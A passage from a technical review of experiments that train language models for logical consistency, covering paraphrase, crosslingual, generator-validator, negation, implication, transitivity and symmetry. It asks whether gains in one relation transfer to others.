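The difference may come from what each kind of training replaces. An untrained small model that has to answer at once does badly, so almost any grasp of the costs improves its answers. An untrained model that can write out its reasoning works out a calculation to suit the terms of each offer. Training gives it fixed layouts for the framings it has seen, and it may then try to fit an unfamiliar offer into one of them. This interpretation is consistent with the results, since training with written-out reasoning failed to beat prompting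 on decision error only for framings left out of training.

Written-out training also did not reliably keep beliefs steady. It helped the four models with the most room to improve, but Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B already preserved their probabilities about as well with a prompt, and on some tests they did no better or slightly worse after training.

A further test removed one or both costs from half of the items and replaced them with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as how long the intervention takes. A coherent model should then report its probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. When giving short answers, the models correctly identified what information they had on 11% to 43% of items before training and on 85% to 99.7% after. Learning to spot missing costs seems to have interfered with applying the costs that were given. Among models giving written-out answers,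 those trained on the mixed task misapplied the costs on 9% to 50% of the complete items, while those trained only on complete items erred on 2% to 18% of the ones they received. For five of the six models, the best arrangement was to have one model check for missing costs and pass complete cases to another, which made the decision. A model with a single general habit of coherent decision-making should not need this split, although models this small may lack the capacity for both tasks.

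For all these results, Yamin and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training, using several prompts. They did not compare it with a model trained for equally long on the same cases without the corrected actions, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question is the simplest way to test a model's consistency, and researchers trained models to pass this test before today's chatbots existed. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where someone was born or which channel first showed a series. They call these kinds of fact "relations", but the logical relation tested is always equivalence. For example, a model had to fill the gap in "Homeland premiered on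 ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...", and was consistent if it named the same channel both times.

The consistency score is the share of pairs of wordings that drew the same answer. This measure is strict. If four of five wordings get one answer and the fifth gets another, only six of the ten pairs agree. BERT-large, a leading language model of its day, scored 61.1% on consistency and 48.1% on accuracy. A program that always named the most common answer for each kind of fact scored 100% on consistency but only 23.1% on accuracy, so high consistency doesn't imply high accuracy.

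Elazar and colleagues then trained BERT with an added penalty for inconsistent answers, and found that it also became more consistent on kinds of fact absent from training. Each kind of fact has its own patterns, and those for a person's birthplace don't fit a television series, so the test changed the wording along with the facts. A model that had only memorized pairs of interchangeable phrases would have improved little on this test. They also report that the trained model was still far from fully consistent.

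Any such gain is harder to interpret because training that taught a model more facts, or made it better at recalling them, would also raise its consistency. Correct answers to the same question agree with each other. On facts that BERT-large got right in at least one wording, 65.2% of its pairs of answers agreed, compared with 48.1% on facts it never got right.

A more recent experiment, in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), used much larger models and measured how much of the benefit remained on a different set of questions. It studied systems that look up documents and base their answers on them. Rewording a question can change which documents such a system finds, and even with the same documents the model may answer differently. The training method, Con-RAG, has the model answer each of six wordings of a question four times. An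 answer earns more reward the more its words overlap with the model's answers to the other wordings. For questions that need long answers, the reward does not depend on whether the answers are correct, and a small penalty for drifting from the original model discourages it from giving the same stock reply every time.

The transfer test used two sets of such questions: ELI5, whose questions ask for plain-language explanations, and Natural Questions, whose questions come from web searches. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Another language model judged whether pairs of answers conveyed the same information.

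| Tested on | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other set | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Consistency, each wording finds its own documents | 53.2 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Natural Questions | Consistency, same documents for all wordings | 68.2 | 72.1 | 75.5 |
| Natural Questions | Accuracy | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| ELI5 | Consistency, each wording finds its own documents | 62.8 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
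| ELI5 | Consistency, same documents for all wordings | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.8 |
| ELI5 | Accuracy | 74 | 74 | 78 |

Training on one set and testing on the other gave between half and two-thirds of the gain from training and testing on the same set. The accuracy figures help to rule out the possibility that the model merely learned safe phrases that suited one set of questions, since repeating those phrases on the other set, where they would be wrong, would have made accuracy collapse. Accuracy fell by four points on Natural Questions, about as much as consistency rose, so that result is less convincing than the one in the other direction, where accuracy stayed level.

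The reward counts shared words, so the model may have learned to repeat phrases instead of giving the same information. Replacing the word count with a measure of similar meaning reduced the overlap in wording on Natural Questions from 22.8 to 18.5, but judged consistency barely changed, from 59.3 to 60.1. The gain therefore does not depend on repeated phrases, at least when the model is trained and tested on the same dataset.

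Some evidence also suggests that the agreement reward itself was responsible for the improvement. On a set of trivia questions, a smaller model's consistency was 73.0 before training, 75.0 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 79.0 after training that rewarded only agreement. The same comparison would be useful for the transfer between question sets. Because Llama-3.1-70B wrote the rewordings for both sets, that test shows transfer to new questions but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ways of rewording them.

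### The same question in another language

Translation is a more drastic change of wording. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) train a model to rank the possible answers to a question the same way in two languages. For each answer, they multiply the probability the model gives it in one language by the probability it gives the translated answer in the other, then rescale the products to sum to one. If the model gives answer A 0.8 and answer B 0.2 in English, but 0.4 and 0.6 in Swahili, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the new target in both languages is about 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. The language in which the model is more confident has more influence on the target. Liu and colleagues found that the model they examined was usually more confident when it was right, which helps explain why accuracy often rose along with consistency.

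To test transfer, Qwen2.5-14B was trained on 390 questions in high-school microeconomics and tested on other school and university subjects. Consistency is how similarly the model ranks the answers in English and in the other language, scored up to 100.

| Subject of the test | Consistency before | Change in consistency | Change in English accuracy | Change in accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
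| Anatomy | 59.5 | +10.9 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Medical genetics | 70.4 | +10.3 | +5.4 | +7.0 |
| High-school maths | 67.8 | +11.3 | +2.4 | +6.8 |
| College maths | 64.3 | +11.4 | −0.4 | +12.4 |

This is the clearest transfer to new subjects among the experiments on equivalence. The model could probably already answer many of the questions correctly in English, and training probably made its answers in other languages more like its English ones. A few hundred questions about microeconomics can hardly have taught it college maths.

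The model may still have learned something fairly narrow. All the questions offered four options, labelled A to D. For example, if the untrained model tended to favour one letter when it read Swahili, training on any subject could have corrected that bias and made its rankings more alike across the two languages on every subject. The languages also stayed the same between training and testing, because each run paired English with one other language. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new subjects, but it does not show whether a model trained on English and German would become more consistent between English and Japanese.

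In another experiment, on English and Swahili, Liu and colleagues varied how far the model's answers in each language had to move towards its answers in the other. When the English answers stayed nearly fixed, consistency rose from 49.4 to 56.6, Swahili accuracy rose by 4.2 points and English accuracy held steady. When the answers in Swahili, the model's weaker language, stayed nearly fixed, consistency rose to 59.5, the highest score, but English accuracy fell by 11.7 points and Swahili accuracy barely improved. Liu and colleagues also point out that consistency between languages isn't always desirable, because the right answer to some questions depends on the culture in which someone asks them.

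### Giving an answer and judging it

A model can also be inconsistent between generating an answer and judging it. In 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for the sum of 7 and 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often a model's judgment of an answer is consistent with the answer it generated.

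A model that approved every answer would pass a naive version of this test, so the tasks involved random choices. In some, the model had to write either a correct or an incorrect answer, chosen at random, and then judge it. In others, it had to pick between two options in random order. A model that guessed would be consistent half the time. Alpaca-30B, an open model, was consistent 60% of the time. After training on its own answers paired with verdicts that agreed with them, it reached 93%. On the scale introduced earlier, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, it rose from 0.20 to 0.86. Its answers and verdicts also became more accurate on average, although the training used no correct answers from outside.

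The improvement extended to tasks outside the training set. In one, the model rewrites a sentence in a given style and then says which version has more of that style. Training on some styles made it more consistent on others, such as humorous and insightful writing. However, the consistent choice in this test is always the rewritten sentence, so a model that had learned to recognize its own rewriting could pass without judging the style. Asking it at random for a more humorous or a less humorous version, as Li, Shrivastava and colleagues suggest when they explain their method, would prevent this.

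### A trained implication, and what remains untested

All the experiments on wording, language and roles reward some form of sameness. For an experiment that trained implication, one has to go to models that answer questions about pictures. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, used pairs of answers in which one implies the other. If the horse in a picture is white, for example, it is not brown. With p for the probability that the horse is white and q for the probability that it is not brown, their penalty is

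−(1 − q) log(1 − p) − p log q.

The penalty is about 2.70 for p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, which violate the implication. It is still 0.69 for p = q = 0.5, which satisfy it, so a model cannot avoid the penalty by being unsure of everything. Giving p = 0 or q = 1 for every picture would avoid the penalty, and the ordinary training term, which rewards correct answers, has to prevent that.

On pictures outside the training set, adding the consistency term raised the share of implications that a general model respected from 76.2% to 78.8%, while its accuracy stayed at about 75%. For a model that answers questions about eye scans, consistency rose from 90.0% to 95.8% and accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%. These gains are modest, but the comparison is good because the other models had the same training without the consistency term, and Tascon-Morales and colleagues repeated each run with five or ten random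 starting points. Reversing the second answer in every pair that clashed raised the general model's consistency to 87.6% but lowered its accuracy to 65.8%.

These experiments are strong evidence that consistency training does more than make a model memorize matching answers for the facts it trained on. Models apply a trained relation to new facts and subjects, though less reliably when the problem takes an unfamiliar form. But even perfect transfer would not make a model consistent on the independent relations. For example, a model could assign a higher probability to Rex being a poodle than to Rex being a dog in every wording and language, and it would still pass any test of equivalence.

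The same holds for decisions. A model that gives two conflicting answers about the bridge could act consistently with each, ordering the road signs in one conversation and waiting in the next.

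## From one logical relation to another

Only a few experiments come close to training a model on one logical relation and testing it on an independent one, and their results differ. In one experiment, training on negation or implication alone did not improve performance on the other. In another, models trained mainly on negation also became more consistent on transitivity, but the cause is uncertain because a comparison is missing.

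### Negation and implication trained separately

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained models with a loss that works for any constraint built from "and", "or", "not" and "if". The loss treats the claims as independent, adds up the probabilities of every combination of true and false claims that satisfies the constraint, and takes the negative logarithm of the total. For example, take the constraint that if Rex is a poodle, he is a dog, and a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to Rex being a poodle and 0.3 to his being a dog. The constraint is violated only if Rex is a poodle and not a dog, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The other combinations have a total probability of 0.37, so the loss is −log 0.37 ≈ 0.99.

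This loss is zero only when the model gives a probability of 1 to either a claim or its negation and 0 to the other. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 are also coherent, but their loss is 0.54 because it is calculated as if the two claims were independent, which gives only a 58% chance that exactly one is true. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty. This prevents it from answering 0.5 to everything, but does not stop it from being certain of falsehoods.

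The first experiment covered only one relation, implication. Calanzone and colleagues used a logical loss to train a question-answering model with 770 million weights on implications about seven subjects, including albatrosses, daffodils and computers, and tested it on implications about 85 others. Among the implications whose premise the model accepted, its answers were consistent with 83% before training and 99% afterwards. After ordinary training on the same facts, without the logical loss, the figure was only 72%. This comparison overstates the benefit of the logical loss, because about nine in ten of the facts were false and the ordinary training taught the model to answer "false" to almost anything. When both kinds of training used three-quarters of the available facts, both reached 98%.

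The second experiment is more relevant here, because it trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on one relation at a time. One version learned only that a claim and its negation must get opposite answers. Another learned implications together with the known truth value of each premise, which works as a truth anchor. A third learned both. The table shows how often each version respected a relation on subjects absent from training. The last column is an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that falls when the model misses true claims or accepts false ones.

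| Training | Negation | Implication | Contrapositive | F1 on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Facts only | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Implication | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Negation and implication | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Negation and implication are independent relations, so training a model on one and testing it on the other shows whether consistency transfers. The implication score fell after negation training, and the negation score fell after implication training.

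The model trained on implication judged almost every plain claim correctly, but it gave the same answer to a claim and its negation 99% of the time. It must therefore have in effect ignored the word "not", accepting "an albatross is not a bird" for the same reason that it accepted "an albatross is a bird". The implication loss scored only plain claims, so training gave the model no reason to treat negations differently. Training on facts alone also lowered the negation score, from 0.34 to 0.10, so much of the damage probably came from training on sentences without "not" rather than from the implication rule.

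The fall from 0.45 to 0.14 after negation training is less informative than it looks. Calanzone and colleagues tested each model with four pairs of answer words and averaged the results. Training apparently used two of these pairs, "true" and "false" and "yes" and "no". Separating the four gives a different picture:

| Answer words | Negation before | Negation after | Implication before | Implication after |
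|---|---|---|---|---|
| True / false | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Yes / no | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Correct / incorrect | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Right / wrong | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

With the first two pairs, negation training worked well but left implication almost unchanged. With the other two, the model failed even on negation, and its F1 score on facts was 0.00, so it accepted almost no true claims. It may have replied in words that the scoring did not recognize. On a different dataset, 1,695 of its 2,635 replies to true-or-false questions were invalid. The average therefore combines cases where negation training did not transfer to implication with cases where the model did not apply even negation when the answer words were new.

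Even the perfect negation score in the yes/no format may reflect a shallow rule. A model that outputs "yes" for every claim without "not" and "no" for every claim with it would be perfectly consistent on negation without using any facts about animals. The low F1 score in that format, 0.44, is compatible with such a rule, but the published tables do not show individual answers.

The contrapositive is an independent relation for the two models that learned one rule, and a derived relation for the model that learned both. Its scores are hard to interpret because the formula printed in the paper counts a violation when the model rejects "Rex is not a dog" and accepts "Rex is not a poodle". Those answers are compatible, since Rex could be a terrier. If the formula is printed correctly, the scores do not measure the contrapositive. If it is a misprint, the rise to 0.82 after training on both rules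 is what one would expect of a derived relation. But when Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on both rules using a different collection of facts, the contrapositive score fell from 0.84 to 0.59, while negation rose from 0.26 to 0.42 and implication from 0.63 to 0.80.

Calanzone and colleagues describe most of the effects between relations as positive transfer. Apart from the contrapositive, the table gives little support for this. The main exception is that, after negation training, the model drew the right conclusion from premises known to be true in 50% of cases, up from 45%. Their advice is more cautious. They recommend training on the constraints that the application needs, or on all of them together when in doubt. The last row of the first table supports that advice, since the model trained on both relations did fairly well on both.

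They also tested the models on 302 science explanations, in which several statements together imply a conclusion. The model trained on implication respected 98% of these inferences, and the one trained on negation respected 51% to 52%. But every statement in the test was true, so a model could get a perfect score by accepting everything. When asked for "yes" or "no", the implication model said "yes" 2,557 times and never said "no".

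*Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) found a related gap in much simpler systems, small networks trained to solve logic problems. The study left certain patterns out of the training, including the negation of an exclusive "or". An exclusive "or" is true when exactly one of two claims is true. Every network trained without the negated pattern failed to apply the negation when it appeared in the test. These networks had no consistency training, but the result shows that a system can fail to apply a logical word to a structure when it has not seen the two combined.

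### Correcting forecasts at answer time

Paleka and colleagues looked for the same kind of spread using ArbitrageForecaster, the forecasting wrapper described earlier, to correct GPT-4o-mini's forecasts.

The wrapper can also correct its own output again. Each extra round for negation doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16 forecasts to answer one question. With paraphrase included, each round triples it, so four rounds take 81. Because the number of forecasts grows so quickly, Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions, which corrected for negation, paraphrase, both, or EXPEVIDENCE, the rule that links a probability to its values with and without some piece of evidence.

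Correcting the forecasts for a relation made them more consistent on it, and further rounds of correction increased the gain. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for EXPEVIDENCE. Correcting for paraphrase after negation did not undo the improvement on negation. But the wrapper did not reliably improve consistency on relations it had not corrected for, and it did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate.

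Making a model consistent on negation need not make it more consistent on other relations. In the earlier Rex example, the model satisfies negation but violates implication by 0.6. A wrapper that corrects for negation would leave those answers unchanged, because it never compares the claim that Rex is a poodle with the claim that Rex is a dog.

Accuracy can rise or fall for a similar reason. Dragonevskiy repaired an untrained model's answers by moving each set to the nearest consistent probabilities. Accuracy on pairs of a claim and its negation rose from 52.7% to 61.2%, while accuracy on pairs that put one claim in two formats fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. Forcing two answers to agree raises accuracy when the better answer corrects the worse one, but the worse answer can also move the better one away from the truth.

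The wrapper's failure to generalize is little evidence about training, since ArbitrageForecaster changes no weights. Training a model to reduce negation violations changes weights that also affect its answers to every other question, so an improvement could spread to other relations. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate the wrapper's corrected forecasts, which would be a proper test, but they report no such experiment.

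### Transitivity after training on negation

The best evidence for transfer to an independent relation comes from Dragonevskiy's experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The training penalized any gap between 1 and the sum of the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation. It also penalized any difference between the model's probabilities for the same claim when posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English. Agreement between the two formats is a form of equivalence. Neither negation nor equivalence implies transitivity or conjunction, so the latter two are independent of the trained relations.

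The claims were about capitals, comparisons such as which of two mountains is higher, and invented people and objects. Every model also trained on real facts with known answers. The main experiment added a truth anchor, which scored the claims in the consistency penalty whenever their truth was known. Dragonevskiy ran this training ten times from different random starting points, and ran a control ten times with the fact training alone.

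| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts, consistency penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation (trained, median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Disagreement between formats (trained, mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity violation (untrained, mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on unseen facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on questions needing a transitive inference | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

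Each violation is the profit an opponent is guaranteed per dollar of tickets traded. For negation, this profit is half the distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, so the typical pair's sum was off by 0.474 before training and by 0.003 afterwards. For transitivity, the opponent trades three tickets, so the profit is a third of the amount by which the conclusion's probability is too low. That amount averaged about 0.011 before training, 0.060 after the fact training and 0.0045 after the full training.

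Transitivity improved in all ten runs, and the average was below both comparison figures. Accuracy on unseen facts did not fall. This looks like result Z, the pattern expected of real transfer, in the invented table in the discussion of controls. It also contradicts Dragonevskiy's own prediction that training on pairs would not improve consistency on sets of three.

The improvement over the untrained model is very small in absolute terms, however, because that model rarely violated transitivity to begin with, which left much less room for improvement than on negation. The coin-flip calculation by Richardson and colleagues showed that transitivity is easy to satisfy by chance. A model that picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would have an average transitivity violation of about 0.014 on Dragonevskiy's measure, compared with 0.167 for negation.

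The larger difference is between the full training and the control, and confidence may explain part of it. Suppose a model is certain that mountain A is higher than B and that B is higher than C, but is wrongly certain that A is not higher than C. The violation is 0.333, the largest possible. A model that was always certain would reach the control's average of 0.020 by making this mistake on 6% of triples. Ordinary fact training pushes answers towards certainty, so it can turn mild errors into severe violations. A penalty or anchor that made the model less sure of doubtful comparisons would reduce these violations without teaching it that "higher than" is transitive. Dragonevskiy reports how informative several models' answers were before training, but not how informative these models' answers were after it.

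The accuracy figures also give no evidence that the consistency penalty helped the models draw transitive conclusions. The fully trained models correctly answered 91.4% of the questions that required a transitive inference and the control models 94.0%, but the results varied too much between runs to show a real difference.

### The consistency penalty and the truth anchor

An earlier experiment used the consistency penalty without the anchor, and its results were much less stable. Two of its four runs, both among the collapsed runs described earlier, answered the transitive-inference questions no better than chance. One run did better, with a negation violation of 0.006, 85.5% accuracy on unseen facts, and a transitivity violation about an eighth of the control's.

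This experiment is also the only one with published results for conjunction.

| Untrained relation, mean violation | Before training | Facts only | Facts and consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Conjunction | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

Compared with the control, transitivity and conjunction show the same pattern. Fact training made the model less consistent, and the penalty prevented most or all of the damage. For conjunction, the control averaged 0.118 (standard deviation between runs 0.013) and the penalized models averaged 0.069 (standard deviation 0.026), so the gap is larger than the usual variation between runs. Dragonevskiy concludes that conjunction did not move beyond noise, which is right if the comparison is with the untrained model. Given the comparison with the control, though, it is misleading to say that consistency transferred to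 transitivity but not to conjunction.

The collapsed runs weaken both results, though, because any run that ended with answers near 0.5 would have lowered both averages. Dragonevskiy does not report results for conjunction in the later experiment with the anchor, where eight of the ten runs passed the stability test set in advance. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one narrowly missed the required accuracy.

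Without the anchor, the penalized models were no more consistent on transitivity than the untrained model. They became more consistent than it only in the experiment that added the anchor, which also used more runs, a weaker penalty and a rule for keeping the best version from each run. The anchor could be responsible for this improvement. True comparisons always satisfy transitivity, so a model that learns more accurate probabilities for comparisons should violate it less often, even if training doesn't reward consistency.

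A later test separated the effects of the anchor and the penalty on the trained relations, and it showed that the penalty works on them. The anchor alone more than halved the negation violation, and adding the penalty reduced it by a further factor of about 80, to 0.0015. The anchor did not improve agreement between formats, but the penalty did. The mean was 0.137 with the anchor alone and 0.041 with both.

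Dragonevskiy gives no transitivity figure for the models trained with the anchor alone, which is the most important comparison here. If their violation were also about 0.0015, the improvement would be due to the anchor, and there would be no evidence that negation training had transferred. If it were close to the control's 0.020, the case for transfer would be much stronger.

Dragonevskiy suggests that the effect depends on vocabulary, so that training a model to be consistent about "higher than" in pairs of claims also makes it more consistent about "higher than" in triples. Some measurements taken before training fit this idea. On pairs testing negation or equivalence, Qwen2.5-7B had a median violation of 0.000 for claims about capitals and ages, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. The logic was the same in each case, so the difference must come from the subject matter,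 and probably from how well the model knew it. One could test the idea by training on pairs about heights and then checking whether transitivity improves on ages. Dragonevskiy's transitivity test did not separate new vocabulary from old in this way.

### A new phrase and other models

Dragonevskiy trained the models on a Russian phrase meaning "it is not the case that", then tested them on one meaning "it is false that" to check whether they had only learned a rule for the first phrase. The weights of the original Qwen models had been lost, so the full test used Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a second family.

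With the new phrase, the median negation violation was 0.126 for the control and 0.0052 for the models trained for consistency, whose typical pair of probabilities was off by only about 0.01. The training therefore transferred strongly to the new phrase. The violation was still nearly 700 times the 0.0000076 measured with the trained phrase, so the models had learned something about the particular wording as well as something more general. Both phrases are explicit negations placed before a whole sentence, so the test does not show how the models would handle a sentence like "Rex is anything but a poodle".

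In the Phi-3.5 results, the typical pair became almost perfectly consistent with the trained phrase, but a substantial minority remained inconsistent, some of them badly. The median violation fell from 0.086 to almost zero, while the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Since no pair can have a violation above 0.5, a mean of 0.076 requires violations in at least 15% of pairs. Dragonevskiy gives only the median for the main Qwen experiment, 0.0015, so a similar minority may have remained inconsistent there.

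The Phi-3.5 results otherwise agreed with the first ones. The mean disagreement between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, accuracy on facts was 82.2% compared with 77.6% for the control, and five of the six runs were stable. On Qwen2.5-7B, training reduced the median negation violation from 0.118 to zero and disagreement between formats from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed, answering only 51.3% of the facts correctly, and another narrowly missed the stability requirement. Four further runs with a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor avoided both problems, which suggests that the settings need adjusting for each model size. Dragonevskiy reports no transitivity results for Phi-3.5 or the 7B model, so the evidence for transfer to an independent relation comes from one small model.

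Another experiment suggests a way to cover more relations without listing them all. Instead of calculating the penalty from known pairs, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to play the betting opponent and choose which pairs to bet on. Half the pairs were decoys with no logical connection, and the network was not told which. It learned to place 75% of its bets on the genuine pairs, and the model trained against it became about as consistent as one trained with the exact penalty. In principle, such an opponent could find violations that no developer had thought of, but in this test the genuine pairs all came from the two relations already in use.

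These unreviewed results all come from one author. Dragonevskiy set the success criteria before each experiment but kept the records private instead of filing them with an outside registry, so nobody else can confirm the dates. He does report several failures against those criteria, including the unstable 7B runs. An independent replication that measured transitivity and conjunction with the anchor alone would be more informative than further runs of the same design.

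### Relations that move in opposite directions

If coherence were a single quantity, training that improved it on some relations should improve it on the rest, whatever the training rewarded. A forecasting model offers a way to test this. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 open-ended questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The reward depended on whether the answers were right and how well the stated probabilities matched the outcomes. It did not depend on consistency, so the training did not target any of the ten relations in the test of Paleka and colleagues.

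The table gives the average violation on their betting measure, for questions about events up to 2028.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| CONSEQUENCE (implication) | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| PARAPHRASE (equivalence) | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| BUT | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| ANDOR | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
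| COND | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| OR | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| CONDCOND | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| NEGATION | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Violations fell for nine of the ten relations but rose for negation, the simplest. The rise of 0.020 was slightly larger than the falls for AND and CONSEQUENCE combined. On Paleka and colleagues' second measure, which is based on simulated futures, negation also got worse, by 37%, as did OR, by 28%, and the average improved by only 4%. The paper's main text gives much larger overall improvements, of 44% and 19%, which do not match its detailed table.

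One possible explanation is that training lowered the model's probabilities in general. Halving every probability would halve many violations. If a model gave 0.6 to Rex being a poodle and 0.5 to his being a dog, halving both would reduce the implication violation from 0.10 to 0.05. But halving could also create a negation violation, because probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for a claim and its negation would become 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5 instead of 1. In the extreme case, a model that answered 0 to every question would pass nine of the ten checks and fail only negation.

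The training could have caused a shift in this direction. In one of Chandak and colleagues' comparisons, Qwen3-8B answered only 19.3% of the open-ended questions correctly before training, so a well-calibrated model would usually have given its answers a low probability. If this tendency carried over to yes-or-no questions, the model would tend to give low probabilities both to an event happening and to its not happening. The paper does not report the average probabilities before and after training, which would show whether this happened.

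## Learned rules: where they are over-applied and whether they chain

Language models are usually pretrained on a great deal of text, so a correct inference after fine-tuning may rest on something memorized during pretraining. Researchers can rule this out by training a model from scratch on invented facts. Because they know everything in the training data, they can tell whether the model has learned a rule, whether it applies the rule where it doesn't hold, and whether it can combine several facts to reach a conclusion.

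### Treating every relation as symmetric

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT from scratch on short invented facts, with a separate dataset for each of six rules. In each dataset, half of the relations followed the rule and half were random. For symmetry, the model usually saw both directions of a fact, such as "Anna is married to Ben" and "Ben is married to Anna". For the test facts, it saw only one direction and had to fill in the missing name in the other.

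The table shows how often the model was right about unseen facts. The examples use ordinary words in place of the artificial strings in the training data.

| Rule | Example of the inference | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Anna is married to Ben, so Ben is married to Anna | 98.4% |
| Equivalence | Birds can fly, so birds are able to fly | 98.3% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
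| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5% |
| Composition | Tigers are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so tigers are faster than snails | 0.01% |

The score for symmetry is misleading because the model also reversed nearly all the facts with random relations when Kassner and colleagues tested them. The training data had contained no clear evidence that a relation can fail to be symmetric, so they repeated the experiment with facts like "Anna manages Ben" and "Ben manages Carla", which suggest that managing runs in one direction. The model memorized these facts perfectly but still reversed 85.15% of the unseen asymmetric facts.

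The same thing happened with inversion. From "John loves soccer" the model could infer that soccer thrills John, but it might also infer that soccer loves John. When the training data included evidence against such reversals, precision on inversion fell from 87.2% to 17%.

A consistency check would detect this over-application only for some relations. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Anna is the parent of Ben" and also 0.9 to "Ben is the parent of Anna". At most one of these claims can be true, so their probabilities should sum to at most 1. They sum to 1.8, a violation of 0.8. But Anna and Ben can admire each other, so giving 0.9 to both "Anna admires Ben" and "Ben admires Anna" is coherent. If the model got one of those claims by reversing the other, detecting the mistake would require facts about who admires whom.

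Transfer is therefore useful only if the model applies the rule selectively. As Kassner and colleagues note, most English verbs describe asymmetric relations. Suppose a model knows 1,000 facts, 100 of which involve symmetric relations. If it reverses 98% of those and 85% of the rest, roughly the rates in the two experiments, it will draw 98 correct conclusions and 765 unjustified ones. A model that never reversed anything would miss only 100 correct conclusions. A developer who trains on "is married to" should also test "is the parent of" and "admires", and probably include such relations in the training data as counterexamples.

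BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, showed signs of the same problem after ordinary training on natural text. They completed "is the opposite of" symmetrically in 179 cases and inconsistently in 71. But they gave many of the same completions for "is the same as", including "high is the same as low". They had probably learned that opposites occur together, without learning what "is the opposite of" means. Kassner and colleagues warn that their results from invented facts may not hold for much larger training sets.

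### Rules that appear suddenly

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, ran a similar experiment with more data. They trained small GPT-2-style models, which predict text from left to right, on facts about invented people linked by relations such as "father", "son" and "friend". The training data stated these facts in both directions. Each test prompt used new names, gave one fact, such as "A is the father of B", and ended with "B is the son of" for the model to complete.

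With 2,000 groups of people in the training data, the models almost never completed the sentence correctly. With 10,000, they were right in 95% of cases for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones. Varied wording mattered just as much. When the data described each of the 10,000 groups in one paragraph instead of ten differently worded ones, the scores fell to 13.5% and 18.7%. An ordinary GPT-2 model already trained on natural text followed the same pattern. It still scored below 40% after further training on 30,000 groups, but reached about 99% after training on 50,000.

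These jumps make failed transfer harder to interpret. A consistency experiment with a few thousand examples in one wording might find no transfer to other cases, even though ten times as many examples, or more varied ones, would have produced it.

However, the test does not show that the models applied the rules selectively. The right completion was always A, whether the relation was symmetric or had an inverse, so a model could pass by writing whichever name was missing from the second sentence. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching might solve some of their questions. A test of selectivity would also include prompts such as "B is the father of", where A would be wrong.

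### Negation in unfamiliar combinations

The model that Kassner and colleagues trained had difficulty with negation. Its training data linked opposites, so that anything big was not small. Precision was 20.5% when the data contained 1,000 attributes but 91% when it contained only 125, probably because the model saw each pair of opposites more often with fewer attributes.

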